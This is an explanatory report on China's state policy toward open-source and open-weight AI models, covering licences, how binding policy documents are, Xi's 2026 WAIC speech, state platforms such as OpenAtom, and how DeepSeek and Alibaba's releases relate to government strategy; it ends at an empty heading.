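# China's State Policy on Open-Source and Open-Weight AI Models

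## What are open-weight models, and when did open source enter Chinese state policy?

China's government has encouraged open-source technology since the late 1990s, and by 2017 this included artificial intelligence. Since 2025 it has renewed that encouragement at home through the AI+ initiative, a programme to spread AI through the economy and society, and abroad through the Global AI Governance Action Plan. In the same period, Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many of the world's most used open-weight models, which are AI models that anyone may download and run. The state also limits what these companies may publish, and in October 2026 it drafted further export controls. Observers disagree about how far the policy explains the releases and how long the state will keep tolerating them. Both questions depend on what a company gives away when it opens a model and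 on how binding Chinese policy texts are.

### What a developer gives away

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine the model's output for a given input. DeepSeek's R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, has 671 billion of them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as open-weight if people are free to download, use and modify its weights.

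Developers seldom release the weights alone. For the four Chinese model families that Meinhardt and colleagues compared, the developers also published the architecture (the plan of how the numbers combine), some code and a technical report. They usually withhold the training data and training code. Outsiders can therefore run the model and train it further, but cannot inspect the data it learned from or repeat the training from scratch.

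For that reason, many people object to calling such models open source. Arcesati and Meinhardt (2021), in *China bets on open-source technologies to boost domestic innovation*, define open source as developing technology publicly and collaboratively, with source code that others may copy, edit and share. By that standard, a model's data and training code would also have to be public, and few models qualify. Chinese usage is looser. According to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, "open source" mainly means open weights for AI models.

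The licence determines what a downloader may do with the files. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which was originally written for software and lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the work as long as they include the copyright notice. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, which is about as permissive and also explicitly permits the use of any patents involved. The startup Moonshot AI released its Kimi K2 model under a modified MIT License that requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to credit the model.

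Terms this generous were fairly new in 2025. Weeks before R1, DeepSeek had released its V3 model under a licence that Meinhardt and colleagues read as limiting redistribution and large-scale commercial use. Alibaba had restricted the 3-billion-parameter version of its earlier Qwen 2.5 to research. A stricter licence gives the developer grounds to sue, but it does not physically stop a user in another country from ignoring it.

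The alternative to open weights is access through an application programming interface, or API. The user sends a request to the owner's servers and receives an answer, but the weights stay with the owner. The owner sees the traffic and can refuse a request, close an account, fix a fault for every user at once or switch the model off.

A developer that publishes weights gives up those powers over every copy. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and adapt it. DeepSeek, for example, trained smaller versions of R1 on top of other companies' open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, the latter from the American company Meta. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that users can also turn a model to harmful ends, including cyberattacks, without asking its developer. Hardware sets some limit on use, since the most capable models can need millions of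 dollars' worth of it to run at full capacity, though developers also publish versions small enough for a smartphone.

No one can recall an open-weight model after its release. The developer can delete the files from its download page, but copies that people have already downloaded remain. There is no central record of where people run open models, so neither the developer nor a government could expect to find every copy. Chinese regulators can still police the services that companies build on the weights inside China, but they have no such control over copies abroad. A state that wants to keep a model from spreading therefore has to act before the developer publishes it.

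### How to read Chinese policy texts

Chinese AI policy appears in several kinds of text, which differ greatly in legal force. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the formal ranking. Laws adopted by the Congress (China's legislature) or its Standing Committee come first, followed by the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's central government, and then the rules of individual ministries.

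A ministry rule binds companies. According to the legal database Climate Change Laws of the World, the minister signs the rule, the ministry publishes it, and its title often contains "provisions" or "measures". Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry may not use a rule to reduce people's rights or add to their obligations without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. A ministry would need such a basis to make companies apply for a licence before publishing weights.

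The State Council announced the AI+ initiative in an "opinion". Opinions, notices and circulars fall outside the Legislation Law, and Climate Change Laws of the World concludes that they lack the force of law. Horsley, in *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents*, nevertheless describes them as generally binding, and lecture slides from the University of Würzburg say that officials treat them as law in practice, although formally they are not. These accounts are mostly compatible, because an opinion directs ministries and provinces rather than companies. The ministries and provinces then write their own plans, budgets and rules, through which the policy reaches companies.

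The State Council issued its 2017 AI plan in this way, as a notice, and officials used the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction* (2019) to carry out the part on shared platforms. Horsley reports that since 2018 agencies have not been allowed to use these lower-level documents to create licensing requirements or penalties without a legal basis. The documents are therefore much better suited to encouraging activities than to prohibiting them.

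Five-year plans set the direction for the whole economy. The PRC government's *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021) contains fairly few numerical targets and a great many priorities, so a mention there signals official favour more than a commitment to act by a certain date.

A leader's speech has no legal force, but it can matter more than a rule. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, describes how people across the system quote Xi's words to advance their own aims, whether in a fight over regulation or in a grant application. His words are often ambiguous. "Openness", for instance, need not mean open source, because Chinese leaders also use it when discussing trade and investment.

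Drafts for comment need the most caution, because they bind nobody until a ministry adopts a final text, which can be quite different. Ministries usually publish a draft rule and take comments for about 30 days, according to the Library of Congress (2014). In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft rule on generative AI that would have required developers to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and output. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, call this standard effectively impossible. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, the search company Baidu and others lobbied quietly, and the final version, published in July 2023, was considerably softer.

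The principle that development and security carry equal weight recurs in speeches and in binding rules, including the 2023 rule on generative AI. Webster connects it to Xi's 2014 statement that "development is the foundation of security, and security is a precondition of development". The Chinese word for security also means safety, so "security" here can cover anything from a faulty product to a threat to the state.

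The formula does not decide particular cases. Webster thinks the government knows the two aims can conflict and insists on both anyway. Singer and Sheehan think China's leaders loosen control when they believe the country is behind in technology and tighten it when they believe it is strong. Few rules applied to AI between 2017 and early 2020. A crackdown on technology companies followed, when Chinese firms dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the government relaxed again after American chatbots showed how far China trailed. By their account, a success like R1 should bring tighter control. But the economy was weak when R1 appeared, which favours leniency, and Singer and Sheehan expected the combination to make Beijing's next moves unusually hard to predict.

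### Open source in policy before 2025

Chinese officials first took up open source to depend less on American software. In 1999 the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched Red Flag Linux, a state-funded project to replace Microsoft Windows with a system built on freely available code. In 2014 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology endorsed OpenStack, an open-source system for cloud computing, and promoted it among state-owned companies.

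Arcesati and Meinhardt (2021), in *China's Open-Source Tech Development*, date open source's first appearance in Chinese state plans to the winter of 2016–17. In December 2016 the State Council encouraged research units dedicated to open source in its plan for information technology, and a month later the industry ministry called for a collaborative open-source ecosystem in its plan for the software industry. Each plan covered a single sector. The government added open source to the national five-year plan in March 2021, encouraging open-source algorithms for AI and promising support for open-source communities. Lu (2024), in *开源推动人工智能高速发展*, an article in the industry ministry's newspaper, describes the pledge to support communities as the first of its kind, and quotes further promises to improve the law on open-source intellectual property and to encourage companies to open their source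 code and hardware designs.

The document that later AI policy echoes most, the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), came between those dates. The plan aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and "open-source and open" was one of its four basic principles. The other three concerned technological leadership, systematic planning and the dominance of the market. Under the open-source principle, the State Council asked industry, universities and research institutes to innovate jointly and share the results. It also wanted civilian and military institutions to exchange technology in both directions, and Chinese researchers to take part in AI research worldwide. Elsewhere, the plan listed machine-learning software frameworks, public data sets, standard test data and cloud platforms as resources to share.

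Downloadable language models are missing from that list because Google researchers had published the design behind today's language models only weeks earlier, and nobody drafting the plan could have known what would come of it. According to Singer and Sheehan, Chinese leaders at the time saw AI as a set of separate applications such as speech recognition, surveillance cameras and factory automation. The State Council endorsed shared technology in general. In the same plan, it called for AI development that is "safe, reliable, and controllable", so the formula included security from the start.

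Events in 2019 gave the policy more urgency. In May the telecommunications company Huawei lost its licence to use Google's Android system on its phones. In July Chinese developers learned that GitHub, the American code-sharing website, had cut off users in Iran because of US sanctions. According to Arcesati and Meinhardt, officials concluded that open-source code was a fairly safe way to obtain foreign technology, because US export controls had largely spared it, but that Washington might close this route and China would then need its own communities and hosting sites. In 2020 the industry ministry chose Gitee, a Chinese rival to GitHub, as the national platform, and Chinese companies set up the OpenAtom Foundation to look after open-source projects.

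The ministry's next software plan, for 2021 to 2025, set a target of two or three open-source communities with international influence. The technology blog Interconnected counted 27 uses of "open source" in the plan. According to TechRadar's *China set to embrace open source in new software push*, the ministry conceded that China had a weak open-source culture and too little control over the underlying technology. At this stage the government still worried mainly that China might lose access to code written elsewhere.

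Two shocks in the autumn of 2022 turned attention to language models. In October the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training AI and of the machinery for making advanced chips. In November the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Chinese commentators asked why their country, five years into a national AI plan, had nothing comparable. Singer and Sheehan judge that the chip controls, which had seemed to threaten the existence of Chinese AI, had only a modest effect, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and the American manufacturer Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. The controls did push developers to use computing power more efficiently. Many Chinese laboratories adopted mixture of experts, a design in which the model uses only some of its weights for each piece of text. R1, for example, uses 37 billion of its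 671 billion weights.

Open weights also helped the laboratories catch up, since many of them began by building on Meta's Llama. Meanwhile, the government brought open source into its diplomacy. In October 2023 Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, which included a line encouraging open-source AI and also criticized unnamed countries for forming exclusive groups to hold back others' progress.

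DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Investors had not expected a small company from Hangzhou to come so close to the best American systems, and Nvidia's shares suffered the largest one-day loss of value in US stock market history. Singer and Sheehan judge that China's leaders seem to have been surprised as well. Webster writes that when Chinese leaders speak of "open source and openness" today, they are referring to open weights, although the phrase keeps its broader meaning. The State Council had used it in 2017 to urge Chinese institutions to share with one another, and after R1 it also described a product that a Chinese company had released worldwide.

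## What do the government's documents and speeches promise, and who carries them out?

Six months after DeepSeek released R1, China's government made open source part of its offer to other countries. Premier Li Qiang, who heads the State Council, opened the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, days after US President Donald Trump published a plan for American dominance in AI. According to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*, Li warned that countries must weigh AI's development against its security risks, and stressed governance and open-source development. He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that the government tentatively planned to base the organization in Shanghai.

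### The Action Plan and the AI+ opinions

The conference published a longer text the same day, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Under the fifth of its 13 points, governments, companies and universities should build open-source communities across borders and "secure, reliable" platforms to host them. They should also share basic resources, so that countries waste less money repeating one another's work and more people can use AI.

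The same point includes two provisions for control, a compliance system for open source and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. The plan does not specify what either would require or who would write them.

The plan is also vague about what countries should share. It lists technical and API documentation but not model weights. It limits the "open flow" of technology to "non-sensitive" resources without defining the term. A government could therefore classify a powerful model as sensitive, keep it at home and still comply with the plan. This matters for the export controls that China drafted in October 2026.

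Much of the plan is an appeal to developing countries, which Chinese officials usually call the Global South. It includes support for AI suited to each country's conditions and a central role for the United Nations in closing the digital divide. Under the plan, countries that lead in AI should help the others with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training courses and shared datasets. Open models suit this appeal because a country that cannot afford to train a large model can still adapt one. But nearly every sentence in the plan is about what "we", meaning all parties, need to do. China took on no particular share of the work, and the plan has no budget or deadlines.

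The organizers of the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) launched the International Open Source AI Cooperation Initiative at the opening ceremony. The Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) summarizes it as a call for joint development, shared governance and respect for intellectual property.

A month later the State Council turned to its own officials. It addressed China's State Council's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), its detailed plan for the AI+ initiative, to every provincial government and ministry. The council adopted the text on 21 August and published it five days later. Item 11 covers open source and contains these measures:

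- support open-source AI communities, gather models, tools and datasets there and open them up, and cultivate high-quality projects;
- set up ways to evaluate and reward contributions to open-source AI, and encourage universities to count such contributions towards students' course credits and academics' records of achievement;
- support companies, universities and research institutes that are looking for new ways to apply open-source technology;
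- speed up work on an open-source technology system and community open to the world, with projects and development tools that have international influence.

Because this list includes models, item 11 comes closer to endorsing open weights than the Action Plan does, but it doesn't require any company to publish anything. The State Council told officials to support, encourage and cultivate, and let them decide how.

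The council's most specific measure encourages universities to count academics' work on shared code, but leaves the decision to them. Academics mostly advance by publishing papers, so a researcher who spends a year maintaining shared code may have little to show a promotion committee. If universities counted that work, more researchers could do it without hurting their chances of promotion. In a related step, 17 universities and eight companies and research institutes formed an "AI open alliance" in Guangzhou, under the guidance of the Ministry of Education, to pool resources for AI (Zou, 2025, *New AI alliance to foster open-source tech network*).

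Elsewhere in the opinions, the State Council set targets for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It set no target, deadline or budget for open source. In item 13 it promised more public money for AI and fuller use of government procurement, but did not make openness a condition of either. It put the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's economic planning agency, in charge of coordinating the initiative, but did not assign item 11 to a specific ministry.

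In a section on global cooperation, the opinions also call AI an international public good and promise that China will push for AI technology that is "open-source and accessible". Later documents set similar goals for single industries. The government's opinions on AI in manufacturing include the goal of a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

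### The five-year plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, came out in March 2026 and contains less on open source than the AI+ opinions. One sentence, in a passage on the digital economy, promises to strengthen the open-source ecosystem and improve its operating mechanisms. Another, in a box on the AI+ initiative, concerns open-source technology and communities at the global level. The plan also commits the government to carrying out the AI+ initiative in full, which indirectly includes item 11. But the section on developing AI models, which covers new architectures, more efficient training and paths towards general AI, does not mention open source.

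In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. He also quoted the government's annual work report, which said Chinese models lead the global open-source ecosystem and promised to support open-source AI communities. He thinks none of this prevents a company such as Alibaba from keeping more of its models closed. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, found the plan as a whole "long on aspirations and short on specifics", and the sentences on open source fit that description.

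### Xi's speech at WAIC 2026

Xi Jinping attended WAIC in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. He made four points about AI in his keynote, published in an official English version as *Full text* (Xi, 2026). In the first, on openness and growth, he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In the second, he called for AI that is "secure and controllable", backed by laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also criticized countries that stretch national security too far, which Sheehan takes as a dig at the United States. The other two points concerned cultural diversity and global governance. Near the end, Xi said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

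In the official text, Xi encouraged open source in one sentence and promised nothing about what Chinese companies would release in future. Some journalists heard a firmer endorsement. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) reports that he vowed to challenge American dominance by releasing open-source models, and that the startup Moonshot reinforced the message by unveiling a very large open model at the same conference.

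Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China gave a more careful version of this reading in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference. She thinks Xi showed that China is not ready to give up open source, because the popularity of its models offers a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. But she expects the government to test models more thoroughly before release and to set stricter rules on what companies may publish.

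Webster notes that Xi's appeal for control came directly after his appeal for openness. He concludes that the government has embraced open models without yet deciding how to balance openness and control, and he rejects the idea that Xi "doubled down" on open weights regardless of the risks. Sheehan's annotations support him. Xi's 2023 proposal on AI governance contained a very similar line, so Sheehan treats the new one as a restatement of existing policy. He would have expected a stronger statement if the leadership were fully committed, since open models are China's best selling point abroad and much of the speech was a pitch to foreign governments. Xi also introduced the conclusion with an old saying about wise people adapting to change, which suggests to Sheehan that the present policy could change if the technology does, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

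Webster's interpretation fits the text better. Xi had an ideal occasion to guarantee that China would keep sharing its best models, but he repeated a familiar sentence. He didn't weaken that sentence either, although media reports were already suggesting that China might restrict access to its open models, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentions in the same DigiChina collection. Companies could keep publishing weights, but they had no assurance that they could still do so the following year.

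The warning about loss of control is harder to interpret. According to Sheehan, Chinese officials have used "control" to mean the state's control over technology, humanity's control over AI, and the control of industrial systems that might go wrong. Arcesati believes that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically, and that he probably meant AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended. She does not think it shows that China's leaders share foreign AI safety researchers' worries about whether an AI's goals match those of its makers. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, saw a change in emphasis, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches or mention it only in passing. All these meanings of control are relevant to open weights, because a developer cannot recall the weights after release.

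Xi was much more specific about aid. Over five years, China is to provide 5,000 places in AI training programmes for people from developing countries, set up AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, including the African Union and BRICS, and give 30 countries access to a weather warning system called MAZU. Sheehan points out that the training offer could be very modest if the courses are short, since 5,000 places is about 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. He suspects that China will follow through less than it did on the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad, because the economy is weaker and public revenue is shrinking.

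The World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li had proposed a year earlier, was also founded that week, with its headquarters in Shanghai. It had 29 founding members, according to the Sinica Podcast. Schaefer sees it as a rival to Western-led bodies and a way of steering developing countries towards Chinese AI. She thinks it is more attractive than most of the technology organizations China has tried to found before, but wants to see a broader range of countries join before she calls it a success.

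On the same day, the NDRC and other departments issued an action plan on international AI cooperation, which may be the new organization's first programme. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", although the plan does not name the organization. The plan covers eight areas, including data, computing power and training. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the NDRC encouraged countries to build international open-source AI communities together, within an ecosystem that is "open, inclusive, secure, and well-governed". This goal was already in the Action Plan of 2025, but a powerful Chinese agency is now responsible for it.

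### OpenAtom and AI Huanxin

At home, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology does much of the practical work on open source, mainly through the OpenAtom Foundation. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and other companies founded this nonprofit in June 2020 with the ministry's backing. Wikipedia's *OpenAtom Foundation* also lists the server maker Inspur, the security company Qihoo 360 and China Merchants Bank among the founders. The foundation has remained close to the ministry. In March 2026 it elected Xie Shaofeng as its chair, after he had spent two decades at the ministry and served as its chief engineer.

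OpenAtom takes in open-source projects, organizes their communities and sits on the committees that write national standards. Its best-known projects are two operating systems, OpenHarmony, which is the basis of the system on Huawei's phones, and openEuler, which runs servers. openEuler accounted for 57.3% of new server operating system installations in China in 2025, according to China Policy, a research firm that tracks Chinese government policy.

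China Policy also explains how the foundation can help an open project find buyers. Government agencies and state-owned enterprises hesitate to rely on software controlled by a single company, which could raise prices or change direction. Moving the project to a foundation makes it look more like shared infrastructure. The foundation helps build a community around the project, a state standards institute can then write standards for it, and state-owned enterprises can buy products based on it. A voluntary national standard on open-source licences, in force since March 2025, makes this easier by setting out what each licence requires. This process is currently the closest link between openness and state procurement, but it relies on standards and buyers' confidence, and no rule requires agencies to prefer open products.

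OpenAtom added AI to its work in October 2025, when it presented a new version of AtomGit, its code-sharing site, and a community for AI models and data. Pandaily's *New AI Community Launches with Full Support for Domestic GPUs and NPUs* (2025) lists the partners as Alibaba Cloud, the developer website CSDN, Beihang University and an institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group. Xiong Jijun, a vice minister of industry and information technology, endorsed the project. The site supports Chinese-made AI chips, so it also serves the older aim of depending less on American technology. AtomGit then had 1.6 million developers, and Jiang Tao of the foundation announced that within three years the site would have ten times as many developers and forty times as many models.

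By the summer of 2026, the "national-level" open-source AI community had more than 11 million users and over 70,000 models, according to a ministry official quoted in China Electronics News (2026), a newspaper the ministry supervises. The official also said that the national open-source foundation was incubating more than 50 projects. The community is presumably AtomGit's. If so, it had reached more than two-thirds of its three-year target of 16 million developers in under a year, although the ministry may count users more broadly. China Policy gives about 170,000 models for ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site, and more than two million for Hugging Face, the American site that developers worldwide use most. The state has therefore built a substantial alternative in case Chinese developers lose access to foreign sites, but most open models are available elsewhere.

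A second platform, AI Huanxin (roughly "AI Renewal"), comes under a different state body, the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which oversees the central government's companies. The commission presented it at WAIC in July 2025, and the telecommunications operator China Mobile leads it. GMT8 Press' *Artificial intelligence "Renewal Community" open source platform has been released* (2025) listed 244 industry-specific models at launch and 25 founding bodies, including state-owned and private companies, universities and standards institutions. A few days later, China Daily's *Innovation platform for smart tech launched* (2025) reported 274 open-source models and 10 proprietary ones, perhaps because it also counted general-purpose models.

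The platform also offers computing power. China's three big telecommunications operators contributed more than 2,000 Chinese-made AI chips, which companies, universities and individual developers can use along with the models and data. The founders published 40 descriptions of valuable uses for AI in 16 industries. AI Huanxin is one of the few measures for open-source AI that have both a responsible body and actual equipment. But its main purpose is to bring Chinese models and chips into Chinese industry, and its catalogue includes proprietary models, so a developer can take part without publishing its weights.

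### Public money for open source

The AI+ opinions, the Action Plan and the five-year plan's passages on open source contain no budget. Local governments have done the most. Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, have each adopted policies for the open-source industry, according to China Electronics News.

Under its plan, Shanghai wants to have 100 companies with open-source businesses, more than 200 high-quality projects, over 3 million open-source developers and one or two communities with international influence by 2027. The last target is ambitious for one city, since the industry ministry had wanted only two or three such communities nationwide by 2025. In China Daily's *Shanghai unveils action plan to boost establishment of open source system* (2025), the chief engineer of the city's economy and informatization commission promised to coordinate the work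 and encourage districts such as Pudong to experiment.

Guangdong, the southern province that includes Shenzhen, has made openness a condition for funding. An advance notice from the Guangdong Department of Industry and Information Technology, *广东省工业和信息化厅关于组织开展2026年人工智能与机器人产业创新发展资金开源相关项目申报入库工作的预通知* (2025), invited open-source communities in AI and robotics to apply to the province's innovation fund for 2026. A community had to use a licence that lets others freely use, modify and distribute its code, and host the code on a public platform. The department's formal call that followed required applicants to be registered in the province and to carry out their projects there. DeepSeek and Alibaba would therefore need a local entity to apply. The conditions concern communities that share code, so a company that only posts the weights of a new model might not qualify.

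Shanghai also pays for some open tools. Under the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市进一步推动“AI+制造”发展的若干措施* (2026), a platform that prepares industrial data can receive up to 20 million yuan (about $3 million), and its tasks include building open-source tools for handling the data. The measures also offer up to 20 million yuan for advances in areas such as industrial AI models, AI models for coding and AI agents, without asking the developer to publish anything.

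Most of the larger support for AI has no link to openness either, and a company can benefit from all of the following programmes without releasing its weights. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, in the DigiChina collection on the five-year plan, describes government purchases of computing services and a rapid rise in bank lending to technology companies, with some large banks aiming for growth of around 30%. In April 2026 the industry ministry began a campaign to give small and medium-sized businesses cheaper computing power by the end of 2028. Cheng (2026) presents the campaign as a way to help these businesses adopt AI.

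## How do the releases of DeepSeek and Alibaba fit the strategy?

DeepSeek and Alibaba were publishing weights well before the government made its promises in July and August 2025. Alibaba launched Qwen in April 2023, and the first generation included an open model with 72 billion parameters. DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, V3 that December and R1 in January 2025. So the Action Plan and the AI+ opinions cannot explain the releases that made Chinese open models famous. Older and vaguer encouragement, such as the State Council's 2017 plan, could at most partly explain them.

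The companies' terms do not follow the policy closely either. They became more generous in the months before the two documents and have since become stricter for some of the largest models.

| Date | Release or document | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Qwen 2.5 | Open weights, some sizes for research only |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Open weights, limits on large-scale commercial use |
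| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Open weights, MIT License |
| Early 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Closed, API access only |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| July 2025 | *Global AI Governance Action Plan* | Calls for open-source communities across borders |
| August 2025 | AI+ opinions | Tell officials to support open-source communities |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Open weights, custom commercial licence |
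| September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Open weights, MIT License |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed, API access only |
| December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |

### What the two companies have opened and kept closed

DeepSeek has opened its models more consistently than Alibaba. In April 2026 it opened a preview of V4 in two sizes, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion (DeepSeek, 2026). In September it added V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters and can also process images. Franzen (2026) notes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* that businesses may use it commercially, and DeepSeek lists it under the MIT License, as it did R1. In December the company set safety conditions for opening its most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

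Alibaba has long published open models in many sizes and sold larger "Max" models, which until 2026 it offered only through its own services. 腾讯科技's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article from Tencent's technology news desk, traces this split back to the first generation of Qwen. On 12 August 2026, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, but the paid cloud version had extra features for business use, as 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) reports.

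Three months later Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which is the same size, but kept its weights closed. This looks more like a return to habit than the break with earlier flagships that Stan (2026) describes in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, since Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model Alibaba had ever opened. On 4 December the company opened a small model from the new family, Qwen4-35B-A3B, which anyone may download and use commercially, according to 钛媒体's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B*. It has about a seventieth as many parameters as Qwen4-Max, and merve and Yakefu (2026), in *Welcome Qwen 4*, recommend running it on people's own devices.

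Licences for the largest models have also tightened. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 only asked big commercial users to credit the model. Under the licence for its successor K3, a company that sells the model as a service and earns more than $20 million a year from it must sign a separate agreement, which can give Moonshot up to 30% of the revenue. Alibaba planned a similar arrangement for Qwen3.8-Max but was still settling the percentage in early August, according to a Reuters story relayed by 凤凰网. Qwen released the model under its own licence instead of Apache 2.0.

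Such licences may have legal consequences for users in Europe. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, doubts that the licence of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, another Alibaba model from that August, qualifies for the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models.

Other Chinese companies show a similar pattern. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organizations that had released powerful open models by December 2025. Z.ai, a startup that grew out of Tsinghua University, published GLM-4.5 under the MIT License in July 2025 and has since released GLM-5.2 as an open model. Moonshot released two open models in 2026: K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July and the larger K3.1 Pro in autumn. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Shanghai company MiniMax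 also plans to open-source new models.

### Why a company would give its weights away

DeepSeek began as an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its research. It had no famous brand and no cloud business. Publishing a strong model is a quick way for such a laboratory to gain credibility with researchers elsewhere, because they can test the model themselves. Webster argues that other Chinese startups learned from the attention DeepSeek received how much an open release can help them attract investors and talented staff. In its V4 announcement, DeepSeek advertised low costs and strong performance and named artificial general intelligence as its ultimate goal. It did not mention national policy, but a product announcement would not normally do so.

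Scarce chips give Chinese companies another reason to publish their weights. Webster points out that a company with limited computing power struggles to serve all its users while also training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve some of those users on their own hardware. After Moonshot published K3's weights, the American hosting companies Fireworks AI, Together AI and Baseten soon offered the model to their customers. DeepSeek charges twice as much for V4.1-Flash at peak hours as at other times, which is also consistent with a chip shortage, although a company with plenty of chips might do the same to spread demand.

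Alibaba, China's largest cloud provider, releases open models partly to advertise its cloud services. It markets Qwen as an "AI operating system" for businesses and names the computer maker HP and the drug company AstraZeneca as clients. Until the summer of 2026, developers paid to run Qwen on Alibaba's cloud but could mostly run it for free in their own data centres. Alibaba hoped that enough users of the free version would become cloud customers.

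One weakness of this strategy is that a rival cloud company can download the same weights and sell the same service. The larger and more expensive the model, the more revenue Alibaba risks losing. It can limit the loss with a revenue-sharing licence or, more reliably, by keeping the model closed. Commercial interest can therefore explain both Alibaba's many open models and its closed flagships, whereas a government policy of openness would explain only the open models.

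Competition led more companies to open their models. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's most prominent defenders of closed models, but the company opened its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, a month before the Action Plan. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the reversal to pressure from the success of permissively licensed rival models.

### How much the state contributed

Meinhardt and colleagues, writing for Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI and its DigiChina project, conclude that state support played a "substantial" role in the success of open-weight models but was not the only cause. They mainly mean long-term investments. The government expanded engineering education and paid for public AI research, which trained many of the people who now build these models, and it supported the building of computing centres. Direct subsidies to developers of open models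 were less important, and DeepSeek appears to have received little or no direct state support before its breakthrough.

Singer and Sheehan add two older forms of state help. Censorship and regulation kept major Western competitors out of the Chinese market, so domestic technology companies could grow there without them. The state also invested through venture capital funds. Chinese governments created an average of 238 such funds a year between 2013 and 2018. Some of today's laboratories, including Z.ai, have public investors.

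All of this helped Chinese companies build good models, but it explains much less about why they published them, since the same engineers and computing centres would have been just as useful for closed models. Meta in the United States and Mistral in France also opened their weights, without Chinese state encouragement. Any argument that the state played a large role in openness itself has to rest on the general climate, in which companies knew that officials approved of open source and could expect some goodwill for it. That influence is real but hard to measure, and Meinhardt and colleagues do not try to quantify it.

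The state became much more active once the models had succeeded. Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after V3 had attracted attention. Leaders then encouraged local governments to adopt AI faster, and by March 2025 at least 72 local government agencies had reportedly built DeepSeek models into their systems. Open weights suited these agencies because they could run the models on their own premises and keep their data there. Official attention also reportedly led to travel restrictions on some DeepSeek executives.

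The government may have contributed most to openness by not stopping companies from releasing weights. Webster has no doubt that it could do so, by legal or other means. Officials evidently did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The releases, then, fit the strategy mostly because the government adopted a practice that companies had already found useful.

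### How widely people use the models

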